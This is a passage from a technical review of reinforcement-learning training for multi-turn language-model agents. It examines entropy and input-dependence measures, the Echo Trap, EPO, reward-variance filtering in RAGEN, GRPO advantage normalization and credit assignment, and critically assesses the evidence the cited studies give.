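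The scores are less exact for real models. Wang and colleagues caution that they equal true entropy and mutual information only if the scoring model matches the distribution that produced the traces. The mutual information estimate also depends on the batch. A trace's average probability across the batch's P prompts is at least 1/P of its probability under the true prompt, so the estimate for a whole trace cannot exceed log P, or 3 bits with 8 prompts. The similarity of the prompts matters too, because very different prompts are easier to tell apart than eight similar Sokoban grids.

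A high score doesn't prove that the model uses what it has read. A trace that copies the player's coordinates and continues with boilerplate could be easy to match to its prompt, even if the coordinates have no effect on the moves. Whether the reasoning supports the decision is a separate question, called faithfulness.

The measure is also likely to miss copying from one turn to the next, which Du and colleagues called the Echo Trap in their self-correction study. The input X includes the model's earlier turns, so a repeated answer already appears in its own context but not in the others. This makes the answer easy to match to its context, and input dependence looks high. Comparing successive answers directly, for instance by edit distance, is a better test for this repetition.

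### What a correlation of 0.39 means

Wang and colleagues compared several measures with task success across runs that differed in their entropy bonus, KL penalty and choice of training prompts. They used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. It is +1 if runs with a higher value of the measure always have higher success and −1 if they always have lower success. The best measure of input dependence had a correlation of +0.39. It was a version of the margin that samples all turns of an episode and scales the result by its spread within the batch. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

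A correlation of +0.39 is moderate at best. Its square is 0.15, so differences in input dependence account for about 15% of the variation in the success rankings, compared with about 2% for entropy. If the figures are roughly normally distributed, the run with higher input dependence would be more successful in about 63% of pairs, versus 50% by chance. That may be enough for an early warning but not for choosing between two runs.

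The correlation of +0.39 between input dependence and success may overstate the link. It is the best result among several measures on the same runs, so it would probably be lower on new ones. With fewer than about 26 independent runs, a correlation of this size would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The runs also include different settings of a prompt filter that raised both input dependence and success, so some of the correlation may come from the filter rather than from input dependence causing success.

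Three Sokoban runs with different filters show how much the measures leave unexplained:

| Prompts kept for training | Best success rate | Traces matched to their prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the highest reward variance | 22% | 86% | 1.28 |
| Half with the highest reward variance | 44% | 89% | 1.47 |
| Chosen by response length | 16% | 91% | 1.65 |

The success rates differ by a factor of almost three, but input dependence and entropy are similar in all three runs. The least successful run has the highest input dependence. In another filtering comparison, input dependence fell while success rose. A model needs to use its input to solve varied puzzles, but it can do so and still reason badly.

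The negative correlations for entropy are so close to zero that they mainly suggest success neither rises nor falls steadily with entropy, although *RAGEN-2* concludes that entropy points in the wrong direction. Entropy could still matter a great deal. If success suffers both when entropy is very low and when it is very high, the two effects can cancel out in a rank correlation.

### The dispute over entropy

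The original RAGEN experiments give some support to both concerns. Wang and colleagues list a drop in entropy among the signs of the Echo Trap. But they also say that entropy should decline steadily during effective learning, as it did in FrozenLake with GRPO. They link rapid rises or erratic changes in entropy to collapse in Bandit and Sokoban, also with GRPO. On this account, how quickly and steadily entropy changes matters more than whether it rises or falls.

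Most researchers studying single-turn training have worried about falling entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe entropy collapse tended to be worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Clipping limits, the reuse of old rollouts and the variety of the training data all affected entropy. Because entropy depends partly on these training settings, a single safe value for all training runs is unlikely.

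According to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), preventing entropy collapse can cause an entropy explosion, in which the policy becomes so random that noise drowns out the learning signal. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. In the paper's run with a model of 8 billion weights, this prevented entropy collapse, but performance still stalled later.

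Agents can also suffer ordinary entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. Tai and colleagues consider a strong entropy bonus from the start a poor remedy because pressure to explore can disrupt learning if it is applied before a collapse, even though it helps afterward.

### EPO and swings in entropy

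Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EPO*, argue that the main problem in multi-turn training is uncontrolled swings in entropy, not a steady loss. They studied tasks of more than 30 turns with a reward of 1 or 0 only at the end. The same weights control every turn, so a change that encourages exploration early in an episode also affects the later turns, when the model should be using what it has found. These effects can build up over the episode because there is no reward along the way to correct them. The team calls this the exploration-exploitation cascade failure.

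Their method, EPO (entropy-regularized policy optimization), adds two terms to the usual training objective. One is an entropy bonus averaged over all tokens, turns and trajectories. The other is a penalty on tokens whose entropy lies outside a band around the average entropy of all earlier training steps. For a token with entropy H and a historical average H̄, the penalty is proportional to

$$\max(0,\ \kappa_l \bar H - H) + \max(0,\ H - \kappa_r \bar H)$$

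The constants κ<sub>l</sub> and κ<sub>r</sub> set the lower and upper edges of the band. The penalty's weight is largest at the start of training and falls by almost half by the midpoint.

The team tested EPO on ScienceWorld, a text-based school laboratory where the agent might have to find out whether a material conducts electricity, and on ALFWorld, where it does household tasks such as putting a mug in a coffee maker. They used models with 7 billion weights for ScienceWorld and 3 billion for ALFWorld, and ran each setting three times. The table gives average success rates after training had settled.

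| Benchmark and base method | Familiar task variants: without EPO | With EPO | New task variants: without EPO | With EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, PPO | 38.4% | 96.8% | 39.1% | 96.2% |
| ScienceWorld, GRPO | 81.6% | 83.8% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| ALFWorld, PPO | 72.3% | 73.4% | 70.9% | 74.3% |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 63.3% | 75.8% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

The paper's headline figure of a 152% improvement comes from PPO on ScienceWorld. Without EPO, entropy fluctuated severely and rewards stagnated, whereas with EPO, entropy declined smoothly from 1.2 to 0.3 as rewards rose. An entropy bonus without the smoothing penalty reached only 50% to 60% success, so the penalty seems to account for much of the gain.

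The other rows make it hard to treat cascade failure as the general problem of multi-turn training. GRPO without EPO already reached 81.6% on ScienceWorld with the same model, so replacing PPO with GRPO would have brought most of the gain. Xu and colleagues explain this by saying that GRPO is less prone to swings because it compares attempts within a group. But EPO helped GRPO much more than PPO on ALFWorld, which doesn't fit that explanation well. PPO's average peak on familiar ALFWorld variants fell from 95.8% to 85.4% with EPO.

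The experiments also didn't test an effective lower limit on entropy, because κ<sub>l</sub> was 0 in all the runs. Entropy can't be negative, so a limit of zero never triggers, and a model that always wrote the same text would incur no penalty. κ<sub>r</sub> was 2 throughout, so the smoothing term only penalized tokens with more than twice the average entropy. The results therefore support limiting high entropy in an unstable run, but they don't test whether the band prevents a collapse.

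*EPO* argues mathematically that the danger grows with the length of the episode. If entropy drifts by δ in the same direction at every turn, the deviations add up to δ + 2δ + … + 10δ = 55δ over ten turns. If the band keeps each deviation to at most δ, the total is at most 10δ. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that entropy always drifts in one direction without EPO and that EPO always keeps the policy within the band. The experiments don't measure either total.

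The direct evidence that early and late turns are linked is also unclear. *EPO* tested an entropy bonus with more weight in early turns and less in later ones. Its introduction describes the resulting entropy curves as nearly identical to those with equal weights, and presents this as proof that the turns can't be controlled separately. But a later section reports that entropy in the late steps fell too quickly with the unequal weights. If so, the weights did affect early and late steps differently.

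EPO's successful run lost three quarters of its entropy, more than the 63% lost by the failing search agent. The figures come from different models and tasks, but they illustrate why the alarm that Tai and colleagues use checks the score as well as entropy. Stable entropy does not guarantee success either, since in Du and colleagues' study it did not improve revision.

### Repetition while entropy rises

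In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) suggest a way to connect entropy collapse with entropy swings. They trained Qwen and Llama models on ALFWorld and WebShop and found that entropy often went through several cycles in a single run, falling, rising sharply and then slowly declining. Entropy first fell as the models learned to format their actions correctly.

They trace the surge to trajectories that have become too similar. When the model's internal representations of successful and failed attempts are close together, an update that makes a failed attempt less likely also makes successful ones less likely. In their analysis, the average log-probability of a group of trajectories changes in proportion to

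$$\sum_j A_j c_j$$

where A<sub>j</sub> is the advantage of trajectory j and c<sub>j</sub> measures how far its gradient overlaps with those of the group. Take a successful attempt with advantage +1 and overlap 0.2, and a failed one with advantage −1 and overlap 0.8. The sum is −0.6, so on average the attempts become less likely. Probability then moves from common responses to rare ones, and entropy rises. The new variety makes trajectories less similar, which lets the model concentrate on successful attempts again until the next surge.

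During these surges, the models repeated more sentences within a single response and chose more product attributes that didn't appear on the page. If such a response still earned a reward, training reinforced it, and the repetition often persisted after entropy fell. High entropy and repetitive text can occur together because many of the continuations the model might choose may be repetitive.

Li and colleagues tested their explanation with SEAL, an extra training objective that trains the model to separate successful from failed attempts in its internal representations. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights trained with GRPO, SEAL raised success from 81.0% to 83.8% on ALFWorld and from 77.0% to 80.1% on WebShop. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, success on WebShop had collapsed to 0% with GRPO alone but reached 79.7% with SEAL. Surges also became weaker, which supports the explanation.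 But SEAL also labels every token according to whether its trajectory succeeded, and that extra signal might help for other reasons.

In their account, trajectories can lose variety before entropy rises, so the rise might result from the narrowing called the Echo Trap. The search agent's steady decline shows that not every agent follows this cycle.

### What each measure can and cannot show

No single measure covers all the signs of an Echo Trap. A useful check would compare the current model's reasoning, actions and rewards with those of an earlier checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts.

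| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Whether the next-token choices are becoming more certain or more random | Whether the certainty is justified, or whether different tokens lead to different strategies |
| Entropy of reasoning per input | Whether repeated attempts at one prompt produce different text | Whether the text responds to the prompt or contains valid reasoning |
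| Input dependence | Whether the reasoning differs from one prompt to another | Whether the reasoning is correct or affects the action; it can also miss copying between turns |
| Variety of actions | Whether the model still tries different moves in the same situation | Whether an untried move would have been better |
| Reward variance | Whether attempts at one prompt score differently, so that the task reward can teach the model something | Whether the differences come from strategy or luck; zero can mean mastery or uniform failure |
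| Success in k attempts | Whether a solution is still within the model's reach | Whether the model found it by sound reasoning or guessing, or would find it on the first attempt |

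## How training on its own output narrows a model

Training can make a model less varied even when the reward is correct and the algorithm works as designed. In the first RAGEN study, Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning over-amplified shortcuts already present in the model's reasoning and so suppressed exploration. The full argument has five steps:

1. The model trains only on outputs that it has sampled itself.
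2. Training makes the patterns in high-scoring outputs more likely.
3. The model samples the alternatives less often, so it gets less evidence about how good they are.
4. Attempts at the same prompt become alike and earn similar rewards.
5. The part of the update that comes from the task fades, while the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and random noise keep changing the weights.

Steps 1 and 2 describe how the algorithms work, but steps 3 to 5 are claims about what happens in practice and need evidence.

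### Two competing strategies

Suppose a model has two strategies for solving a puzzle. One succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%, and at first the model uses each half the time. Each update multiplies a strategy's share by exp(success rate) and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. After t updates, the weaker strategy's share is

$$\frac{e^{0.8t}}{e^{0.9t}+e^{0.8t}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.1t}}$$

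The weaker strategy's share of attempts falls to 27% after 10 updates, 8% after 25 and about 0.7% after 50. By then, about 90% of groups of 16 attempts contain only the stronger strategy. If each update uses 32 attempts, as in RAGEN, the model tries the weaker strategy about 230 times, however long training lasts. Almost all of those attempts come in the first 50 updates.

Designers usually want a model to drop a weaker strategy, but this does harm if the strategy would have improved with practice. If it needed 1,000 attempts to reach a 100% success rate, the model would drop it too early. Dropping it also does harm if it works where the stronger strategy fails. Suppose the stronger strategy always fails on the same tenth of the puzzles, and the weaker one solves those. A model that still used both could solve every puzzle within a few attempts, while one that used only the stronger strategy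 would stay at 90%. A model could also avoid this loss by learning which strategy to use for each puzzle.

How fast the shares change depends on the update rule. The model could instead compute the shares by applying a softmax function to two adjustable scores, with each update moving the scores along the gradient of the expected reward with a step size of 1. The weaker strategy would then still have about 13% after 50 updates, because the gradient shrinks as one strategy becomes rare. Language models follow neither rule exactly, because they use the same weights for every strategy and every prompt.

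The starting shares matter too. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* analyses how a model's starting point affects its later learning, and uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics". In the example above, a better strategy that starts at 1% needs 46 updates to reach half under the multiplication rule, but about 540 under the gradient rule, which is about two-thirds of the 800 updates in a full RAGEN run.

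An entropy bonus is supposed to prevent such losses. If the bonus has weight β and applies directly to the choice of strategy, the best balance between reward and entropy gives each strategy a share proportional to exp(success rate / β). With RAGEN's weight of 0.001, the weaker strategy would be e<sup>100</sup> times rarer than the stronger one, so the bonus would be far too weak to preserve it. Keeping it at 10% would take a weight of about 0.046. The real bonus applies to tokens, so a model can earn it by varying its wording while using a single strategy. But when two strategies earn exactly the same reward, the bonus is the only systematic influence on their shares, even if it is tiny, which makes step 5 plausible.

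### How traits spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training pipelines. Researchers can use these measurements to compare and test qualitative arguments like the five steps above.

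Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, address the same question with the Price equation, a formula that biologists use to calculate how far a population's average for some trait shifts between generations. A trait here is any measurable property of an output, such as agreeing with the user or opening with a stock phrase. If the trait score s of a given output doesn't change during training, the average level T of the trait changes in one update by

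$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where ω is an output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. A trait spreads when the outputs that show it gain probability. In the two-strategy example, let s be 1 for attempts that use the weaker strategy and 0 for the rest. The first update under the multiplication rule gives ω = 0.95 for the weaker strategy and 1.05 for the stronger one. The covariance is −0.025, so the weaker strategy's share falls from 50% to 47.5%.

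If no output shows a trait, or every output does, the covariance is zero and selection can't change the trait. This formalizes the point that a strategy the model never tries can't spread. It is slightly weaker than step 3, though, because the equation covers every output the model gives some probability, including ones it didn't sample. Because the weights are shared, an update on one output can also make a similar, unsampled one more likely.

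A trait can spread without helping to earn reward if it tends to appear in outputs that earn reward. Soubki and colleagues call this *hitchhiking*. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt, they trained a policy on a reward that ignored the trait. The trait still became more common when it was correlated with good actions and less common when the correlation was negative. The sentence about picking arm Dragon that opened several of RAGEN's late Bandit responses could have spread this way.

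They also trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included an answer suggested by another person, which was right in 10% to 90% of cases, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. On 512 separate questions, they measured how much a wrong suggestion shifted the model towards that answer. The covariances, summed over 100 updates, closely matched the measured change in this effect.

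The equation is true by definition for any fixed trait, so the match mainly confirms that a limited sample of outputs is enough to estimate the covariance. The calculation needs the probabilities after the update, so it can explain a change but not predict one. A trait can also spread while the model's strategies stay varied.

### Narrowing before reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy examples, often comes before reinforcement learning and can narrow the model before that training starts. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* measured this with Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants. A search program can find all the best moves in these small games, or approximate them in the largest variant, so the researchers could calculate how much variety a model could keep at a given accuracy.

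Take a position with n legal moves, of which k are optimal. If the model chooses an optimal move with probability p, the highest possible entropy of its choice is

$$H_{\max} = h(p) + p\log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability p. With 5 legal moves, 2 of them optimal, a model that is right 80% of the time can have up to 1.84 bits of entropy. A perfect player can still have 1 bit by alternating between the two optimal moves. Any entropy missing below this ceiling is variety that the model lost without having to.

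Models trained on one optimal move per position fell well below the entropy ceiling. Most did so in the first few rounds of fine-tuning, before they had become accurate. Reasoning before the move lowered entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the choices were already almost fixed. Accuracy rose substantially in only one of the four games. The study suggests that a model starts with a weak preference for one move, which its reasoning then repeatedly justifies. Models trained on all the optimal moves kept more variety, and those that also reasoned before moving were competitive in accuracy.

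This narrowing would carry over into reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning has made one of two equally good moves rare, both still earn the same reward, so the reward does nothing to make the rare one common again. The study didn't then train its models with reinforcement learning, so it shows only that a model can start reinforcement learning with little variety. RAGEN's models may also have started that way, because they were versions of Qwen already tuned to follow instructions.

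### Do groups become more alike?

There is good evidence for step 4, though some of it reflects models succeeding more often. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that groups in which all eight attempts earned the same reward became more common in every GRPO run. But in some of these runs, the share of valid answers rose from about 53% to over 90%, and attempts that all succeed earn the same reward. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues likewise found more prompts with zero reward variance as the policy improved.

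*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it measures how many different approaches appear among correct solutions only. The range of approaches narrowed in every trained model for which the study could report a result, across six training objectives and two model sizes. Because the study excluded wrong solutions, this narrowing isn't a by-product of avoiding errors. However, the study used a single random seed and one family of models, and another model judged whether the reasoning was valid.

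### The signal-to-noise account

Step 5 is the subject of *RAGEN-2*. Wang and colleagues divide the update into three parts:

$$g_{\text{total}} = g_{\text{signal}} + g_{\text{task-noise}} + g_{\text{reg}}$$

Each training update has three parts. The signal comes from real differences in quality between attempts at the same prompt, task noise comes from luck, such as a slip on the ice, and the third part comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the signal divided by the combined size of the other two parts. Researchers argue that when this ratio is low, updates push the model's reasoning towards templates that don't depend on the input.

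Their main mathematical result limits the size of the task gradient. Let A<sub>i</sub> be the reward of attempt i minus the group's mean, with no division by the standard deviation. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\|g_{\text{task}}\| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i\mid x)\|^2} = \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}\cdot C$$

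The task gradient is at most the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by C, the typical size of the change that would make one attempt more likely. For a group of four attempts with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, this limit is 0.5C. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, it is about 0.004C. A group with a high variance can still have a small gradient if the changes for its attempts cancel out.

The team's measurements agree with this limit. The task gradient shrank as the variance fell, while the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed flat. It is unclear how small the task gradient became. Wang and colleagues write in the main text that it nearly vanished for the prompts with the lowest variance, but in a figure caption they write that it remained substantial there and carried almost no useful signal. If the caption is right, much of the harmful noise would come from the task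 reward itself.

A flat gradient also shows only the strength of the two restraints, not their direction. Wang and colleagues describe both as independent of the input, but the KL penalty pulls the model towards what the reference model would write for the same prompt. If the reference model's reasoning depends on the input, the penalty should help preserve that dependence. In their experiments, a stronger KL penalty kept the policy near the reference model without raising input dependence. Their argument is stronger against the entropy bonus, which rewards variety on each prompt whether or not the reasoning fits the prompt.

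### Training on one quartile at a time

To test whether reward variance affects learning, Wang and colleagues trained four models, each with 3 billion weights, to play Sokoban. At each step, they ranked 8 prompts by reward variance and used only 2 of them. One model always trained on the top two, another on the next two, and so on.

| Prompts used | Reward variance | Success rate | Input dependence | Entropy |
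|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quartile | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Input dependence falls from each quartile to the next, but success is slightly higher in the lowest quartile than in the third. Wang and colleagues describe both as falling monotonically, and the 0.3-point difference is too small to count against their account. The large drop comes between the second and third quartiles. Finishing a Sokoban puzzle earns 10 points, so a single success among 16 attempts would produce far more variance than 0.2. The lower two quartiles must therefore consist of puzzles that the model always failed or always solved, and the experiment in effect compares these with puzzles that had mixed results.

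The experiment shows that the choice of prompts affects both success and input dependence, but not that the KL penalty and entropy bonus caused the damage on the uniform puzzles. Puzzles with mixed results are also of medium difficulty, and a model may simply learn more from those. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that with yes-or-no rewards, both explanations give the same ranking of prompts. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at one half. A more direct test would train on all the prompts but switch off the KL penalty and entropy bonus wherever the reward variance is low.

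### Near-ties in GRPO

The upper limit on the task gradient doesn't hold for standard GRPO, which divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This makes the root mean square of the advantages exactly 1 in every group whose rewards vary, so the limit becomes C, however close the rewards are.

| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages without division | Advantages in GRPO |
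|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.433 | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.99 | 0.0043 | +0.0025, +0.0025, +0.0025, −0.0075 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within a group, so low variance amplifies tiny differences, whereas under the signal-to-noise account the gradient should be weak. If every other attempt in a group scored 1, an attempt that scored 0.99 gets the same penalty as one that failed outright. In Sokoban, a group of failed attempts can therefore produce a full-sized update that mostly teaches the model to fail in fewer moves. The task gradient vanishes only when the rewards are exactly equal, which leaves just the two restraints acting on the model.

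With yes-or-no rewards, a group is either uniform or contains at least one clear success and one clear failure. Near-ties can't occur, so the account works for uniform groups in GRPO. With graded rewards, the broader idea of a low signal-to-noise ratio still makes sense, but the noise comes mainly from magnified differences in reward. In PPO, advantages depend on the critic's estimates, so an inaccurate estimate can produce a large task gradient even if every attempt earns the same reward.

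### Filtering in StarPO-S

All of these versions suggest the same remedy, which is to train on prompts whose attempts earn clearly different rewards. Wang and colleagues tested this in the first RAGEN study as part of StarPO-S, a stabilised version of their training method. At each step, they ranked the prompts by the standard deviation of their rewards and kept only those ranked highest.

In FrozenLake with PPO, keeping 75% of the rollouts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it through the end of the run. Filtering helped GRPO only modestly. The team made 25% the default but cautioned that such a strict filter may not suit every task.

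Filtering may delay collapse partly because it reduces the number of updates. If each update still used 32 rollouts, keeping 75% of a round would leave 3 updates instead of 4. The unfiltered run would then have collapsed after about 400 updates and the filtered one after about 420. If only half the rollouts were kept, a run of 200 rounds would have 400 updates and would end at about the point where collapse is expected. Wang and colleagues list fewer update steps among the benefits of filtering. They also report higher success rates, which a delay alone would explain only if the unfiltered run had already collapsed.

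StarPO-S also removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit, two changes taken from DAPO. Wang and colleagues found that each change raised success and prolonged stable training. The higher clipping limit makes it easier for a neglected alternative to recover, which counters step 3 of the argument. The benefit of removing the KL penalty fits the signal-to-noise account, but removing it also lets the policy move further from its starting point, which could help for unrelated reasons.

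The team also varied the number of rollouts per prompt while keeping the total fixed, so fewer rollouts per prompt meant more starting positions. It trained the models on ordinary Sokoban and also tested them on Sokoban with unfamiliar symbols and on FrozenLake.

| Attempts per prompt | Sokoban | Sokoban with new symbols | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| 16 | 20.3% | 21.5% | 19.5% |
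| 8 | 20.3% | 19.5% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 20.7% | 25.4% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 19.9% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 19.5% | 22.3% | 12.5% |

Four attempts per prompt gave the best results on both unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that varied prompts help as long as there are several attempts at each to compare. But with 256 test puzzles, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so most of the differences are too small to interpret. The clearest result is the drop on FrozenLake when the model made only one or two attempts per prompt.

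### Filtering in RAGEN-2

The filter in *RAGEN-2* ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%, so the number it keeps varies. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the total is 10 and the filter keeps the first three. In one Sokoban run, it kept 3.2 of 8 prompts on average. Wang and colleagues also reduced the batch for each update and rescaled the loss to keep the steps comparable in size, which makes the results easier to interpret than those of StarPO-S.

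In the main comparison, filtering raised the peak success rate on Sokoban with PPO from 12.9% to 28.9%. The table shows selected results, with the peak success rate in percent without filtering before each arrow and with filtering after it. In MetaMathQA, the model answers mathematics questions and may try again for half the reward. In Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target in a single turn. The results are for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights unless the table lists another model.

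| Algorithm and model | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 10.0 → 9.8 | 23.0 → 22.3 |
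| PPO, Qwen2.5 7B | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |
| PPO, Llama 3.2 3B | 24.4 → 43.2 | 84.6 → 84.4 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 99.2 → 98.0 |

Across all 40 comparisons, success rose in 30, fell in 8 and stayed the same in 2. Most of the losses were under one point. The largest gain was from 19.5% to 79.0%, by a model that received FrozenLake as images. These are peak scores, so they don't show whether a model later collapsed.

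The results for Dr. GRPO don't fit the signal-to-noise account well. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the upper limit on the task gradient applies to it directly. If the restraints outweigh that gradient when it is weak, filtering should help Dr. GRPO a lot. But filtering improved it by only 0.8 points on average, the smallest gain in the study. One possible explanation is that filtering helps ordinary GRPO by removing near-ties, which Dr. GRPO doesn't magnify. The comparison is uncertain, however, because Dr. GRPO learned so little on FrozenLake that something else may have been wrong.

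The benefit of filtering on Sokoban also varied between experiments. In a comparison of batch shapes with the same 3-billion-weight model, filtering raised the success rate from 15.6% to 23.6% with 8 prompts and 16 attempts at each, and from 24.2% to 27.4% with 32 prompts and 4 attempts at each. A run with 128 different prompts and one attempt at each reached 23.6% without filtering, so more varied starting positions worked as well as filtering a small set of prompts. Filtering did reduce the time per step by 26% to 41%.

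### Where filtering fails

Filtering can only help if some prompts are clearly more informative than others. Wang and colleagues propose checking this by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances by the mean of those variances. The ratio was 1.29 and 1.16 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in FrozenLake with GRPO, where it lowered performance. When all prompts have similar variances, the filter discards useful data almost at random. Three settings are too few to establish a rule, and the size of the FrozenLake loss is uncertain. It is 3.0 points in the main comparison and 5.0 in the check of the ratio, while the average gain reported for GRPO would be correct only if FrozenLake had improved by about 2.4 points.

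High reward variance can also come from luck. Wang and colleagues varied how slippery FrozenLake was and found that filtering clearly helped when up to 50% of movement was random, but the advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. Success and input dependence both fell as randomness grew. This fits the signal-to-noise account, since random slips make rewards vary without showing which plan was better. The result would also fit almost any other account of learning, because a noisier game is harder to learn from.

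Another experiment distinguishes input dependence from success. The team kept all 8 Sokoban prompts but trained only on the best and worst attempts at each, which increased the reward variance within every prompt.

| Method | Trajectories per update | Success rate | Input dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 128 | 12.9% | 0.83 |
| Best and worst attempts at every prompt | 64 | 16.8% | 0.20 |
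| Prompts with the highest reward variance | 50.6 on average | 23.6% | 1.80 |

Choosing individual attempts raised success by 3.9 points, while input dependence fell by three quarters. Wang and colleagues explain that picking the extremes amplifies noise when a prompt has little natural variance. That could account for the fall in input dependence, but not for the rise in success. In their account, higher reward variance should improve the gradient, which should make the reasoning depend more on the input and so raise success. Here success rose even though the reasoning depended less on the input. Filtering whole prompts improved both, so it remains the better method, but its effect on success may not depend on its effect on the reasoning.

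Filtering also changes the mix of tasks the model trains on. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) shows that when training discards uniform groups, each task's share of the remaining data depends on how often its groups have mixed results. Suppose two tasks each supply half of the prompts, and 80% of the groups for one are mixed but only 20% for the other. The first task then supplies 80% of the training data. These shares keep shifting as the model improves, so the mix can differ from the one the designers chose.

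A variance filter discards, among other prompts, those that the model always fails in the same way. An Echo Trap does the most harm on these prompts, because a better strategy might exist but the model has stopped exploring. Discarding them prevents useless or damaging updates but doesn't produce any new attempts at them. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* describes SPaCe, a method that instead favors prompts with low rewards. When many prompts have never been solved, SPaCe selects those, so it needs an extra penalty to move training away from groups of prompts that have stopped improving.

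## Credit assignment over many turns

Filtering selects the prompts a model learns from, but it doesn't identify which part of an attempt led to the reward. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each step contributed to the result. When an agent pushes a box onto its target in the fifth turn, the decisive turn may have been the second, when it walked around the box. GRPO gives all five turns the same advantage. Du and colleagues blame this coarse credit for the copying that they call the Echo Trap, and researchers have since proposed many finer ways to divide the reward.

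### Why length makes it harder

Suppose an episode has T turns, and each turn adds an independent random amount to the total reward, with the same standard deviation σ. An algorithm that sees only the total has to detect one turn's contribution against the combined variation of the other T − 1 turns. Independent variances add up, so the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sigma\sqrt{T-1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T-1}}$$

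| Turns | Signal of one turn relative to the noise of the rest | One turn's share of the variance in total reward | Attempts needed to average the noise down to the size of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 10% | 9 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 2% | 49 |

The last column assumes that all attempts make the same choice in the same situation. In practice, attempts at one prompt diverge after the first turn, so even 16 attempts may give only one or two examples of a particular choice in the tenth turn.

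Equal credit is noisy but not systematically wrong. Luck in the other turns raises the advantage of a bad choice about as often as that of a good one, and these errors cancel out over enough attempts. But a long task needs many more attempts, and the policy may settle into a fixed pattern of behavior before then.

Real turns depend on one another and differ in importance. *BRIAR* (2026) gives a more general result for step-by-step reasoning with a reward of 1 or 0. It defines the value of a point in an attempt as the probability of success from there, and the true advantage of a step as the change in value it causes. These advantages are uncorrelated, and their average squares add up to a fixed total. If only the model's own choices affect the result, the total equals the variance of the reward, which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%. If that total is spread equally over the turns, a typical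 advantage is 0.22 per turn with 5 turns and 0.07 with 50. If one turn decides the result, its average squared advantage can equal the whole total, and the true advantage of every other turn is zero.

*BRIAR* also proves that the true advantages shrink to zero as the value approaches 0 or 1. For example, the value is near 0 once a Sokoban box is stuck in a corner, but GRPO still penalizes every later turn as heavily as the push that caused the failure.

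### How many moves to allow per turn

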